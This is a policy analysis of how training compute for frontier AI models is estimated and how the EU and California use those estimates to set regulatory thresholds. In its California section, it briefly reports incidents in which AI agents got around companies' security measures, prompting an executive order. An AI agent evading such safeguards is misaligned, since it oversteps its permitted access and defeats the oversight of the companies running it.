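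Other estimates build on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Inflection reported that it had trained Inflection-2.5 with 40 percent of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP by that estimate. Epoch AI's staff instead recorded 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP, the amount Inflection had reported for Inflection-2, because Inflection-2.5 scored higher than that model on tests. This judgment is reasonable, but the result now depends on a rumor about another company's chips and on a comparison of test scores. It also happens to equal the European threshold.

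### Working backwards from test scores

Sometimes there are not even usable rumors. In that case Epoch AI may infer training compute from a model's results on benchmarks, which are standard tests of abilities such as mathematics or general knowledge. Filling in a missing figure from related data in this way is called imputation. It takes four steps:

1. Collect the benchmark scores of models whose training compute is known.
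2. For each benchmark, fit an S-shaped curve to show how scores rise with compute. Scores start low, climb and then level off as models approach full marks.
3. Find the point on each curve that matches the score of the model in question, and read off the compute at that point.
4. Take the median of the results from all the benchmarks.

Because algorithms improve over time, Epoch AI's staff fitted the curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. They thought the models whose compute they wanted to estimate, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were probably even more efficient, which would tend to make the estimates too high.

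To test the method, Epoch AI took models whose compute was known, hid those figures, and estimated them from the models' scores. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90 percent range of 1.1 to 5.0.

| Model hidden in the test | Known compute (FLOP) | Estimate from scores (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 |
| Qwen2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 |
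| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, with the whole Llama 3 family hidden | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^25 |

These results are good for a method that needs no information about the training run, although the estimate for Qwen2.5 72B is above the European threshold and the known figure is below it. But the test could only include models whose developers had published enough to calculate their compute, and the method is meant for models without that information, which are more often closed. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026), an audit of the evidence on AI progress, found compute estimates for all 35 systems with publicly downloadable parameters, but none for 19 of the 27 closed ones. If closed developers keep efficient training methods secret, the errors for their models could be larger than the test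 suggests.

Estimates of GPT-4.5's training compute disagree, which is some reason for concern. Epoch AI listed it at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP around mid-2025, apparently based on the model's benchmark scores. The hardware evidence suggests a higher figure. Even 40,000 H100s running for 90 days at 30 percent utilization would have performed about 9 × 10^25 FLOP with 16-bit numbers, and using the middle of the ranges for chip count and training time would give well over 10^26. Either the model scored worse than its compute would predict, or OpenAI did not use the whole cluster for the whole period.

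The method also does not work for reasoning models, because their high scores partly reflect extra computation done while answering a question rather than training. Epoch AI therefore did not use it for OpenAI's o1 and o3 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Epoch AI could conclude only that these models probably used more than 10^25 FLOP in training, given their developers' resources and the earlier models they seemed to build on. Most leading models are now reasoning models, so the method is of little use for the newest ones.

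Video models have too few standard benchmarks to fit a curve, so the staff compared them with Meta's Movie Gen, whose reported compute is slightly under 10^25 FLOP. They judged that OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 exceeded 10^25 FLOP because people preferred their videos and both companies had more hardware. The entries for Sora and Veo 2 have no compute figure.

### Why score-based estimates are circular

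An estimate of training compute based on test scores cannot serve as evidence that compute predicts test scores, because the method assumes that relationship.

Estimating a model's training compute from its benchmark scores can make compute look like a better predictor of capability than it is. Suppose one developer trains a model with 10^26 FLOP, and another uses a better algorithm to get the same scores with 10^25. If neither publishes its compute, both models will get the same estimate, perhaps 10^26. A chart of compute against scores will then place both on the curve, hiding the fact that the second model used only a tenth of the compute.

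Imputation hides models like the second one, and a legislator needs to see those models to tell how fast better algorithms are weakening a compute threshold.

Epoch AI advises users to exclude estimates based on benchmark scores from any study of how benchmarks relate to compute. Users can filter them out with the database's field for estimation method. But some estimates are only partly based on scores. Epoch AI's figures for Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Mistral Large 2 combine benchmark results with hardware details, and for Inflection-2.5, staff used test results to adjust a figure from another source. A careful user would have to exclude estimates like these too.

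Score-based estimates are safer for other purposes. Epoch AI used such estimates for 11 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, when it compared Chinese models with those from elsewhere. It had left them out of its main dataset because they were more speculative than most, and adding them did not noticeably change the result. Score-based estimates can also help a regulator count the models above a compute threshold, as long as it understands that it is partly counting models with high test scores.

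Excluding them leaves much less evidence about the most advanced models. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* checked 62 systems for both a compute estimate and a time horizon, the evaluator METR's measure of the length of task a model can complete half the time. Only seven had both, and all seven were closed. The paper warns against treating the missing compute figures as random, since they depend on what each developer chooses to disclose.

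## How accurate are the public estimates?

Public estimates show roughly how much compute the largest models used, but they often cannot show which side of a legal threshold a model is on. Epoch AI's confidence labels allow for errors of a factor of 3, 10 or about 31 in either direction, and many models are closer to the European threshold than that.

### Errors near a legal line

Suppose Epoch AI estimates a model's training compute at 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the European threshold. The chance that the true figure exceeds the threshold depends on how the errors are spread. A simple assumption is that they are lognormal and centred on the estimate, meaning that the logarithm of the true figure follows a bell curve. The true figure is then as likely to be less than half the estimate as more than double it.

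Each label is a 90 percent interval, according to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, and for a Confident entry that interval extends a factor of 3 either side of the estimate. In a bell curve, 90 percent of cases fall within 1.645 standard deviations of the middle, so a factor of 3, or 0.477 in powers of ten, equals 1.645 standard deviations. One standard deviation is therefore 0.477 ÷ 1.645 = 0.29. The threshold is a factor of 2 below the estimate, or 0.301 in powers of ten, which is 1.04 standard deviations. In a bell curve, 85 percent of cases lie above that point.

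| Label | Standard deviation (powers of ten) | Distance to threshold (standard deviations) | Chance that the model exceeds 10^25 | Estimate needed to be 95 percent sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 0.29 | 1.04 | 85% | 3 × 10^25 |
| Likely | 0.61 | 0.50 | 69% | 1 × 10^26 |
| Speculative | 0.91 | 0.33 | 63% | 3.1 × 10^26 |

A regulator who assumed that every such model was above the threshold would be wrong for about 15 percent of Confident entries and 37 percent of Speculative ones. The true error rates may be slightly higher because small models outnumber large ones. An estimate of 2 × 10^25 is therefore more likely to be too high than too low, unless Epoch AI's staff have already allowed for this.

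The estimates in the last column would have to be ten times higher for the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as the largest known training run, so only an entry rated Confident could put any known model above that threshold with 95 percent certainty.

In mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models that it thought were trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. It gave figures for 25 of them, and 14 of those figures were no more than three times that threshold. It named another 22 models that it believed were below the threshold but could not rule out.

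Some of these estimates are more accurate than their labels suggest. When a developer has published a model's parameters and training tokens, as Meta did for Llama 3.1 405B, the error is probably much smaller than a factor of three. Large errors are more likely for closed models, whose true figures outsiders rarely learn.

### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish posted on X that people overestimate how much compute the company uses to train its models. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 FLOP, and some used far less.

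McCandlish gave no figures for individual models and did not explain in the post what the total included. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong forum post, he later clarified that the total includes reinforcement learning and other training after pre-training. If so, his count is close to California's definition, but it may still leave out the computation used to generate synthetic training data, which the EU AI Act includes.

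Epoch AI's list has estimates for five Claude models:

| Model | Estimate (FLOP) | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 1.6 × 10^25 | Test scores |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.6 × 10^25 | Test scores |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4 × 10^25 | Anthropic's remarks about cost |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.0 × 10^25 | Comparison with Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Comparison with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and with rival models |

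McCandlish's statement contradicts none of these estimates, because Anthropic released all five models before 2026. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.6* and *Claude Opus 4.7* list capability scores of 156 and 157 for those two 2026 models, but a capability score cannot contradict a statement about compute.

Claude Opus 4 is the only model in the table with an estimate above 10^26. Its entry is rated Speculative, so by the same arithmetic there is about a 58 percent chance that it exceeded the American threshold. Epoch AI's notes give a narrower range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, or half to twice the threshold. McCandlish's statement makes the lower half of that range somewhat more plausible, but it isn't conclusive because Anthropic may have become more efficient after it trained Opus 4.

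The statement led at least one independent analyst to revise an estimate. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, had put the Opus 4 series at 3 × 10^26 FLOP, assuming 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens per parameter, or 78 trillion tokens. Nesov now suggests 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, or 27 trillion tokens. The usual formula, 6 × parameters × tokens, then gives about 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is a quarter of the earlier estimate and below the American threshold. Both sets of inputs are guesses that Nesov chose partly to fit Anthropic's prices for the models.

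Nesov also points out that the statement covers only "most" models, so it could still be true even if Opus 5.5 and Anthropic's largest 2026 models, Mythos and Fable, all used more than 10^26 FLOP.

Anthropic had corrected an outsider in the same direction before, when it told the writer Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train (Willison, 2025). Epoch AI used similar remarks to make its own estimate, and thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP.

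McCandlish presumably has access to Anthropic's records, which makes the statement better evidence than any outside guess. Nobody outside the company can check it, though, and McCandlish was arguing for a lower legal threshold at the time. The statement is too vague to show how far off any single estimate is, but it suggests that outsiders' guesses about Anthropic tend to be too high.

### Why outsiders might guess too high

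One likely reason is how much Anthropic spends on computing, which came to almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. But most of a developer's compute does not go into final training runs, the ones that produce its released models. Epoch AI found that these runs took 9.6 percent of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute, 12.3 percent of Z.ai's and 22.6 percent of MiniMax's, the latter two being Chinese developers. Anyone who assumed that all of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on such compute in 2024 went into final runs would have overestimated the cost of those runs about tenfold.

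Better algorithms also tend to make estimates of training compute from test scores too high, and Epoch AI declined to estimate the figure for Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro for this reason. IT之家 reports that McCandlish attributes much of the recent gain in capability to better algorithms.

Extrapolation can mislead in the same way. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If Claude models had followed that trend from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, a typical one would have reached 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP a year later, but most of them evidently used less.

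### Developers publish less than they did

Corrections from developers matter more now because developers publish fewer of the details needed to estimate compute. Stanford HAI found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, the size of the training data or the length of training for several of their largest models. Both main ways to estimate compute depend on these details. The largest reported parameter counts have stayed near 1 trillion for three years, probably because the leading companies stopped reporting theirs.

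Stanford HAI classified 95 notable models released in 2025. Of these, 80 came without their training code and only 4 had open-source code. In 2020 the two groups were about the same size. Developers offered 45 of the 95 through an API, an online interface that lets customers use a model without seeing its parameters.

The decline continued in 2026, when the average score on an index of developers' transparency fell to 40 points from 58 the year before, according to Secure Privacy, a software vendor summarizing Stanford's figures. The index covers much more than compute. IBM scored near the top, which suggests that developers could technically disclose more but choose not to. Claude Opus 4.6 was released in February 2026, and *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems* lists its parameter count, architecture and training details as undisclosed.

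In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic began to publish data on pre-training loss, which they had kept secret. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, released the company's record in response to a similar release by OpenAI. Loss depends on algorithms and data as well as compute, so outsiders cannot convert these figures into FLOP without knowing how efficient each company's methods are.

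### Which models go missing

Datasets can contain wrong estimates, and they also omit some models. The most important omissions are probably models that developers use internally and have not released. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's article, describes three such models at Anthropic, from August, September and November 2026. The November model scored 186.3 on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model. OpenAI also had an unreleased model in November.

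McCandlish's statement covered only released models, so any of Anthropic's three internal models could have been trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's counts tend to miss the newest and most capable models because it includes only publicly documented ones.

Less prominent models, by contrast, are missing because nobody has looked hard enough for them. Epoch AI warns that its projections cover only notable models whose compute it can estimate. For a threshold as low as 10^23 FLOP, it thinks the true number of published models could easily be four times higher. The gap should be smaller near the frontier, where developers have more reason to publicize their models.

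Coverage also varies by field. Epoch AI considers language and vision its best-covered fields, and in June 2026 the database had 1,801 language models and 536 vision models from 2018 onwards. Epoch AI expects coverage of specialized areas such as audio generation to be worse.

Chinese models may be underrepresented as well, because Epoch AI's staff find it harder to search Chinese-language documents and websites. Epoch AI made an extra effort to find these models, and a January 2025 analysis included 485 models from China and 1,748 from elsewhere. Epoch AI believes few leading Chinese models are missing. That is plausible for models ranked on public leaderboards, but less so for those that a company or government agency uses privately.

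Epoch AI's search for models above 10^25 FLOP may also have missed models that used a great deal of compute but performed badly. Its staff reviewed recent releases from seven companies with large amounts of hardware, including Google, OpenAI and ByteDance. For less familiar developers, they looked mainly for models whose test scores matched those of models already known to be above the threshold. Leaving out such failures would make compute look like a more reliable guide to capability than it is.

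### Errors that average out and errors that do not

If some estimates are too high and others too low for unrelated reasons, averaging them partly cancels the errors. A single Speculative estimate could be off by a factor of 31. Averaging 25 of them on a logarithmic scale divides the uncertainty on that scale by 5, the square root of 25, so the average would be accurate to within the fifth root of 31, or a factor of about 2.

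This is why a trend can be much more reliable than the estimates it is based on. Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for the growth of frontier training compute is four to six times a year, which is narrow given how rough many individual estimates are. Training compute among the top five models has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020, so even a tenfold error in one estimate would not hide the growth.

Averaging does not remove an error that many estimates share. Epoch AI's figures for Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 both draw on its estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so a mistake in that estimate would affect all three. A flaw in the way Epoch AI infers compute from test scores would affect every estimate made that way.

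The effect of a shared error on a trend depends on whether the error changes over time. If the estimates showed compute growing fivefold each year and all were double the true values, the growth rate would still be correct, but models would cross each threshold about five months later than the estimates indicated. If the estimates were right in 2024 but triple the true values by 2026, the same apparent growth would really be about 2.9-fold each year. A changing error is more worrying because developers are improving their algorithms while disclosing less.

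Choosing the five largest models can add to the problem, since some make the top five only because their estimates are too high.

Other errors make the estimates too low. Many probably leave out most of the compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which has grown, and Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4.5 is lower than the hardware evidence suggests. So it is unclear whether the dataset as a whole is biased upwards, even if guesses about Anthropic are.

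Any overall bias in the public estimates would carry over into the law. Legislators use these estimates to choose a threshold, but a developer's actual training compute determines whether the law covers its model. If legislators set a threshold of 10^26 FLOP to cover models that Epoch AI puts at 1.2 × 10^26, and the models actually used half that much, the law would cover none of them.

### What the estimates are good enough for

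The estimates are precise enough for legislators to choose between thresholds a factor of ten apart, such as 10^25 and 10^26, but not between thresholds as close as 1 × 10^26 and 2 × 10^26. They show clearly that by mid-2025 many models had passed 10^25 and few had passed 10^26.

The estimates also give a rough count of the publicly known models above a threshold, if users treat it as a range. For mid-2025, Epoch AI put 33 models above the European threshold and could not rule out another 22, which suggests a plausible maximum of 55 among the models it examined. Unreleased models would add to that, but public data don't show how many there are.

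A regulator can use the estimates to decide which models to check first. A model that Epoch AI confidently places at ten times the threshold is almost certainly above it. For a model closer to the threshold, the regulator needs the developer's own figures.

The estimates are weakest as evidence for when to change a threshold. They show that training compute has grown quickly, although the recent growth rate is less certain than the long-run rate. Legislators also need to know what models can do at a given level of compute, but for many of the most capable closed models, the compute figure is either missing or guessed from test scores.

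## How have governments used the data to set and revise thresholds?

The clearest case of official use is in the European Union, where outside experts drew on Epoch AI's database when they advised the European Commission to raise its threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. The Commission has so far kept the threshold at 10^25. California must review its threshold of 10^26 by 1 January 2027. Much of the debate about both thresholds is over how many models they will cover in a few years, and the main published forecasts all start from Epoch AI's database.

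### Advice to the European Commission

The Joint Research Centre is the Commission's in-house science service. From September 2024 to June 2025, it ran a pool of 15 outside experts with the EU AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models. The pool produced six studies. The one on compute, *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues, 2025), recommends a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The Joint Research Centre published it as the authors' opinion, not the Commission's position.

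They argue mainly that a threshold of 10^25 covers too many models for a regulator with limited staff to examine properly, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. They would rather use the threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models at any time.

That aim differs from catching every model that reaches a given level of ability. A regulator who wanted to do that would have to lower the threshold as algorithms improve, while one who wanted to catch only the leading models would have to raise it as those models use more compute. Erben and colleagues add two other reasons for raising the threshold: society may learn to cope with abilities that were once dangerous, and the regulator can assess only a limited number of models. They describe the choice of aim as a question for policymakers, but a threshold of 10^26 makes sense only if the aim is to catch the leading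 models.

In April 2025, neither threshold would have selected the intended 10 to 20 models. About 30 publicly available models were above 10^25 FLOP and 2 were above 10^26, according to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025), which took the figures from Epoch AI. Epoch AI projected 10 models above 10^26 by 2026 and about 30 by the start of 2027. If the number grew at a steady rate, it would have passed 20 around August 2026, so the new threshold would have selected the intended number of models for well under a year.

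Erben and colleagues therefore recommend that the enforcing authority review the threshold twice a year, considering the number of models above it, recent gains in capability and evidence on the efficiency of algorithms. They calculate that if the compute used in leading training runs grows four- to fivefold a year, a threshold has to allow for a doubling between reviews. They also suggest publishing a range for future thresholds so that a rule change doesn't surprise developers during a training run, which takes two to six months. In the longer term, they lean towards having a permanent expert body monitor the data continuously.

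Most of the study's quantitative evidence comes from Epoch AI, including the growth rate of training compute, a chart of 231 language models whose prediction errors fall as compute rises, and a comparison of the two main ways to estimate compute. The study also uses Epoch AI's data to forecast how many models would exceed 10^25 FLOP between August 2025 and August 2026, with results ranging from 25 to 2,007. Epoch AI already listed 33 such models by mid-2025, so the low end was out of date almost at once, and no agency could plan its staffing around the high end.

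One of the four authors, Jaime Sevilla, directs Epoch AI, and another, Lennart Heim, helped to build the database. They were obvious people to ask because few others know the data as well, but their study did not give the Commission an independent check on the data. The study is also in tension with Epoch AI's policy of not recommending policies, since its director put his name to a specific number for a specific law. The authors state that none of them necessarily agrees with every claim and that their employers do not endorse the study. Readers in Brussels may still have found it hard to separate the advice from Epoch AI, which keeps the data, particularly as it went on to do consulting work for the AI Office in 2026.

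### Deciding what goes into the total

Changing a threshold achieves little if developers count their compute differently, and Erben and colleagues point out that no standard method exists. They would count all computation that directly contributes to changing the released model's parameters, and allow exclusions only on clear criteria. They would not exempt training meant to make a model safer, because it is often hard to distinguish from training that makes a model more capable, and the same technique can do both.

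To measure compute, they prefer the hardware method, which is based on chips and training time. It works for any training technique, and it lets a developer keep the model's design and the size of its training data secret. But it cannot show which technique used which operations, so it suits a broad legal definition better than one with many exceptions. They would have developers check the result against a count of operations.

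The two methods gave similar results for the models in Epoch AI's database whose developers disclosed enough to try both. Earlier research cited in the study found that the methods usually agree and differ by a factor of two at most. That is accurate enough for most purposes but not for a model close to a threshold, so Erben and colleagues suggest that a regulator allow a margin of error, although they do not propose a size for it.

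Some cases have no good answer, such as when a developer trains ten models with 10^25 FLOP each and combines them into one. Adding up the compute gives 10^26 FLOP, but the paper proposes using the figure for the largest component, 10^25, on the grounds that combining existing models mostly reuses abilities they already have. It acknowledges that a developer could exploit this by spreading its compute over many slightly smaller models. It reports no evidence in 2025 that anyone was doing so, and proposes changing the rule if someone does.

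### Why the European figure has not moved

The Commission can change the threshold without a new law. Under Article 51(3) of the AI Act, in the version on ai-act-law.eu, it does so by delegated act, a Commission measure that amends or adds to the less essential parts of a law. Under Article 97, the delegated act takes effect only if neither the European Parliament nor the Council, which represents the member states, objects within three months.

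The law firm Pinsent Masons reads Article 51(3) as a statutory duty to keep the threshold up to date. The duty has no deadline, however, and the Commission decides when a change is necessary and whether to raise or lower the threshold.

Governments began pressing for a change before the duties on these models took effect in August 2025. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, according to Bertuzzi (2025), *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, a report for the regulatory news service MLex. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, along with a way for developers to rebut the presumption. The Commission planned to brief member states on the subject that September. A submission in the German parliament's lobby register, *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, called for the Commission to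 speed up the delegated act and raise the threshold to 10^26, the same as in the study.

It is less clear what happened next. *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, February 2026) described an internal document in which the Commission gave low priority to the criteria for designating a model "with systemic risk". LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), a digest of the same news, lists a review of the compute threshold among the Commission's plans for that year. Both can be true, because the criteria for designating individual models are separate from the compute threshold. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that by April the Commission still had not committed to updating the threshold, although experts and governments had asked it to and observers expected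 tens of models to pass the threshold within months.

The AI Act's text of 27 July 2026 still set the threshold at 10^25, and no adopted or proposed delegated act to change it had come to light by early December. The Commission has changed only its other threshold, the one for general-purpose models. That was far easier because that threshold is in guidelines, which need no approval from Parliament or the member states.

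The delay now looks less harmful than it did in 2025. If the Commission had taken the experts' advice, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 would probably have avoided the presumption of systemic risk, since they were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, according to Sam McCandlish's disclosure. Anthropic now favors a threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

Erben and colleagues had allowed for something like this. They warned that thresholds would have to come down if algorithms improved faster than training runs grew, and noted that evidence on efficiency at the largest scales was thin because the experiments were so expensive. They also pointed out that the AI Act lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are great enough. That fallback relies on the designation criteria that the Commission set aside in February 2026, so raising the threshold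 first would have left a gap.

### California's yearly review

California's law sets a deadline for reviews but gives the reviewer less power. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to assess the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year and to send the legislature any recommended changes. Only the legislature can change the 10^26 figure. According to the department's page about the review, it must consider similar thresholds elsewhere and align with a federal definition where that is consistent with the purposes of the state law. It must also take input from academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies.

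The remaining factors concern how well a definition works in practice. The department should favor definitions that let a developer know before training whether the law will apply, that are simple to use, and that people outside the company can verify. A compute threshold does well on the first two.

A compute threshold does badly on the third factor, whether outsiders can check the definition, because they can estimate a closed model's training compute only roughly. Leaving fine-tuning and reinforcement learning out of California's total would make it easier to estimate from outside, but would also ignore a growing share of the compute. By contrast, outsiders could check a definition based on test results once the model was available to them, but the developer could not be sure of the result before training. SB 53 does not rank these factors, so the department will have to decide how much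 certainty for developers it would give up to get a definition that others can check.

The department accepted comments until 1 June 2026 and appears not to have published a conclusion about the 10^26 threshold since. As of August, the state's register of agency reports (State of California, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*) showed nothing filed. The department may publish the comments with their authors' names, which would show the definition each company asked for.

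A November 2026 report by California's Government Operations Agency is separate from this review. The agency wrote it with advice from experts whom State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) had brought together to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws. Governor Gavin Newsom issued the order in September, after several incidents in which AI agents had got around companies' security measures. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the agency wants the state to set baseline safety standards for all AI companies and to require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment. It also wants the state to have the power to order an emergency shutdown and to limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor.

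The Governor's summary of these proposals does not mention 10^26 or any other compute threshold. Some of the proposals would make the threshold matter less. If baseline standards applied to every AI company, a developer just below the threshold would still have to meet them. A limit on recursive self-improvement would presumably depend on what a company uses its models for, which training compute does not measure.

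The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published its own guide to carrying out SB 53 the same month. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counts the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. Its summary does not propose a new threshold. It presents the law mainly as a way to produce evidence, with companies designing their own safety practices and disclosing their reasoning, and public bodies checking their claims. On that view, a threshold set too high leaves some models uncovered and also deprives the state of the information their developers would have had to provide.

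In California, too, the people who work on these questions are a small group. Since working on the Carnegie report, two of its writers have joined Coefficient Giving, Epoch AI's main funder. Another has joined Anthropic, and a fourth has joined the California Office of Emergency Services, which the Government Operations Agency consulted for its own report.

### Forecasting how many models a line will cover

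A regulator choosing between a threshold of 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP needs to know how many models will be above each in a few years. The two most detailed forecasts of this are from the spring of 2025. Both use Epoch AI's list of notable models, but their methods differ.

Kumar and Manning begin with the total amount of compute in the world that goes to AI and work down to individual models:

1. They project that total to grow about 4.1-fold a year. This is a weighted average of two estimates, 3.4-fold from an analysis of chip supply and 6.3-fold from the trend in Epoch AI's data, with three times as much weight on the first.
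2. They assume that developers spend 40 percent of it on training models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to running models, experiments and other uses.
3. They assume that the largest model of each year takes between 5 and 50 percent of that training compute, which fixes its size.
4. They divide the training compute among models of different sizes according to the pattern in 296 models from 2017 to 2023, and then draw models at random in each size range until the compute for that range runs out.

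In the last step, compute is divided very unevenly among models. The notable models in the database used a total of about 1.35 × 10^26 FLOP in 2023. About 90 percent of that went to models within a factor of ten of the largest, Google's Gemini Ultra, and nearly 9 percent went to models in the next tenfold range below. If models in the top range had averaged 2 × 10^25 FLOP, that range's share would have been enough to train about six of them. As total compute grows, the same shares are enough to train more models above any fixed threshold.

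Kumar and Manning project, with 90 percent intervals, that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP of training compute by the end of 2028 (median 165) and that 45 to 148 will exceed 10^26 (median 81). They also find that the number of new models crossing a fixed threshold increases every year, so a regulator that can just keep up one year will fall behind the next.

Epoch AI started from the other end, with the largest training run. In Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), its staff projected the size of that run from spending on hardware, the computation each dollar buys and the length of training. They then projected how many notable models developers would release each year and how many of those would come close to the largest, and drew the sizes of the rest from the historical pattern. Three of the inputs vary between scenarios:

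| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware cost of the largest training cluster, 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models released per year, 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Models within a factor of ten of the largest, 2030 | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Total above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 | about 10 | about 30 | about 80 |
| Total above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

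In the median scenario, recent trends continue and training compute grows 4.6-fold a year. In the conservative scenario, companies finish the clusters they are already building and then stop increasing their spending, perhaps because AI disappoints them. In the aggressive scenario, investors expect trillions of dollars in revenue from automation. Epoch AI's staff judged that the training runs in the median and aggressive scenarios would together need an unreasonable amount of electricity by 2030, so they reduced the spending they had assumed. They also polled 13 colleagues, whose average forecasts were close to the figures they chose. The scenarios therefore matched opinion inside Epoch AI in March 2025, which is weaker evidence than a successful past forecast would be.

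The two forecasts are broadly compatible. If Epoch AI's median count grew at a steady rate from 30 at the start of 2027 to 235 three years later, it would reach almost 120 by the end of 2028. That is higher than Kumar and Manning's median of 81 but within their range. The agreement is less reassuring because both forecasts rely on Epoch AI's data. A systematic error in its estimates, such as overestimating compute for closed models, would affect both.

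The choice of method can matter more than the data. Kumar and Manning's upper estimate is 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Erben and colleagues, also using Epoch AI's data, had an upper estimate of 2,007 for August 2026, more than six times as many and over two years earlier. Kumar and Manning's approach rules out numbers like that because the world would not have enough compute to train so many large models.

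### What the forecasts leave out

Both forecasts have the same gaps as the database, which are widest far below the frontier, so neither is a count of the models that a law would cover. When Epoch AI made its projection, it knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP, and only 156 of them were notable. A forecast for 10^25 FLOP will therefore become less complete as the largest models exceed that level by a wider margin.

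Epoch AI also counts a base model and everything built on it as one model. For example, it counts DeepSeek's V3 and R1 once, because the Chinese company made R1, a reasoning model, by further training V3. A law might count them separately, and Kumar and Manning note that the European rules could also reach companies that modify someone else's model. They also give reasons the rules could cover fewer models than Epoch AI counts: the EU would not regulate a model offered only in China, the rules may not apply to models released before August 2025, and a video or image generator may not qualify as general-purpose.

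Missing compute figures affected Epoch AI's forecasts much less than the choice of scenario did. The database had 70 notable base models for 2023 but compute figures for only 44 of them. Epoch AI extrapolated both series to 2030 and got 155 and 140 models a year. It made that calculation before the most recent drop in disclosure, and the two series could diverge again if developers keep publishing less.

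The forecasts are hard to check because the most recent careful counts are about a year and a half old. The count above 10^26 FLOP was 2 models in April 2025, and Epoch AI listed 33 models above 10^25 in the middle of that year. To reach 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, the total would have had to grow fifteenfold in about 20 months.

McCandlish's disclosure is some reason to think the true number will be lower, since Anthropic is one of the few companies that could easily afford such runs. But it is only one company's remark, and other developers may have followed the old trend.

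Even a count in January 2027 might not show whether the forecasts were right. If the database then had 15 models above 10^26, developers may have trained fewer large models than Epoch AI expected, or they may have trained 30 and disclosed too little for anyone to estimate the rest. A count of 30 would also be ambiguous if many of the figures were based on assumptions about how fast training compute usually grows. A proper test of the forecasts would require the developers' own figures.

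### A threshold that follows the largest model

In both forecasts, the number of models above a fixed threshold grows quickly. One way to avoid this is to define the threshold relative to the largest training run so far, for example at a tenth of its compute. Kumar and Manning call this a frontier-connected threshold. They project a median of 14 to 16 new models a year within a factor of ten of the largest run from 2025 to 2028, with a 90 percent interval of 6 to 35. Epoch AI projects 11 such notable models for 2030 in its median scenario. Both medians are within the 10 to 20 that Erben and colleagues thought a regulator should focus on.

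A relative threshold also fits the wording of the AI Act, which defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so a threshold at a tenth of that would be about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Of the 25 models above 10^25 FLOP for which Epoch AI gave figures in mid-2025, at most 11 would have exceeded this relative threshold.

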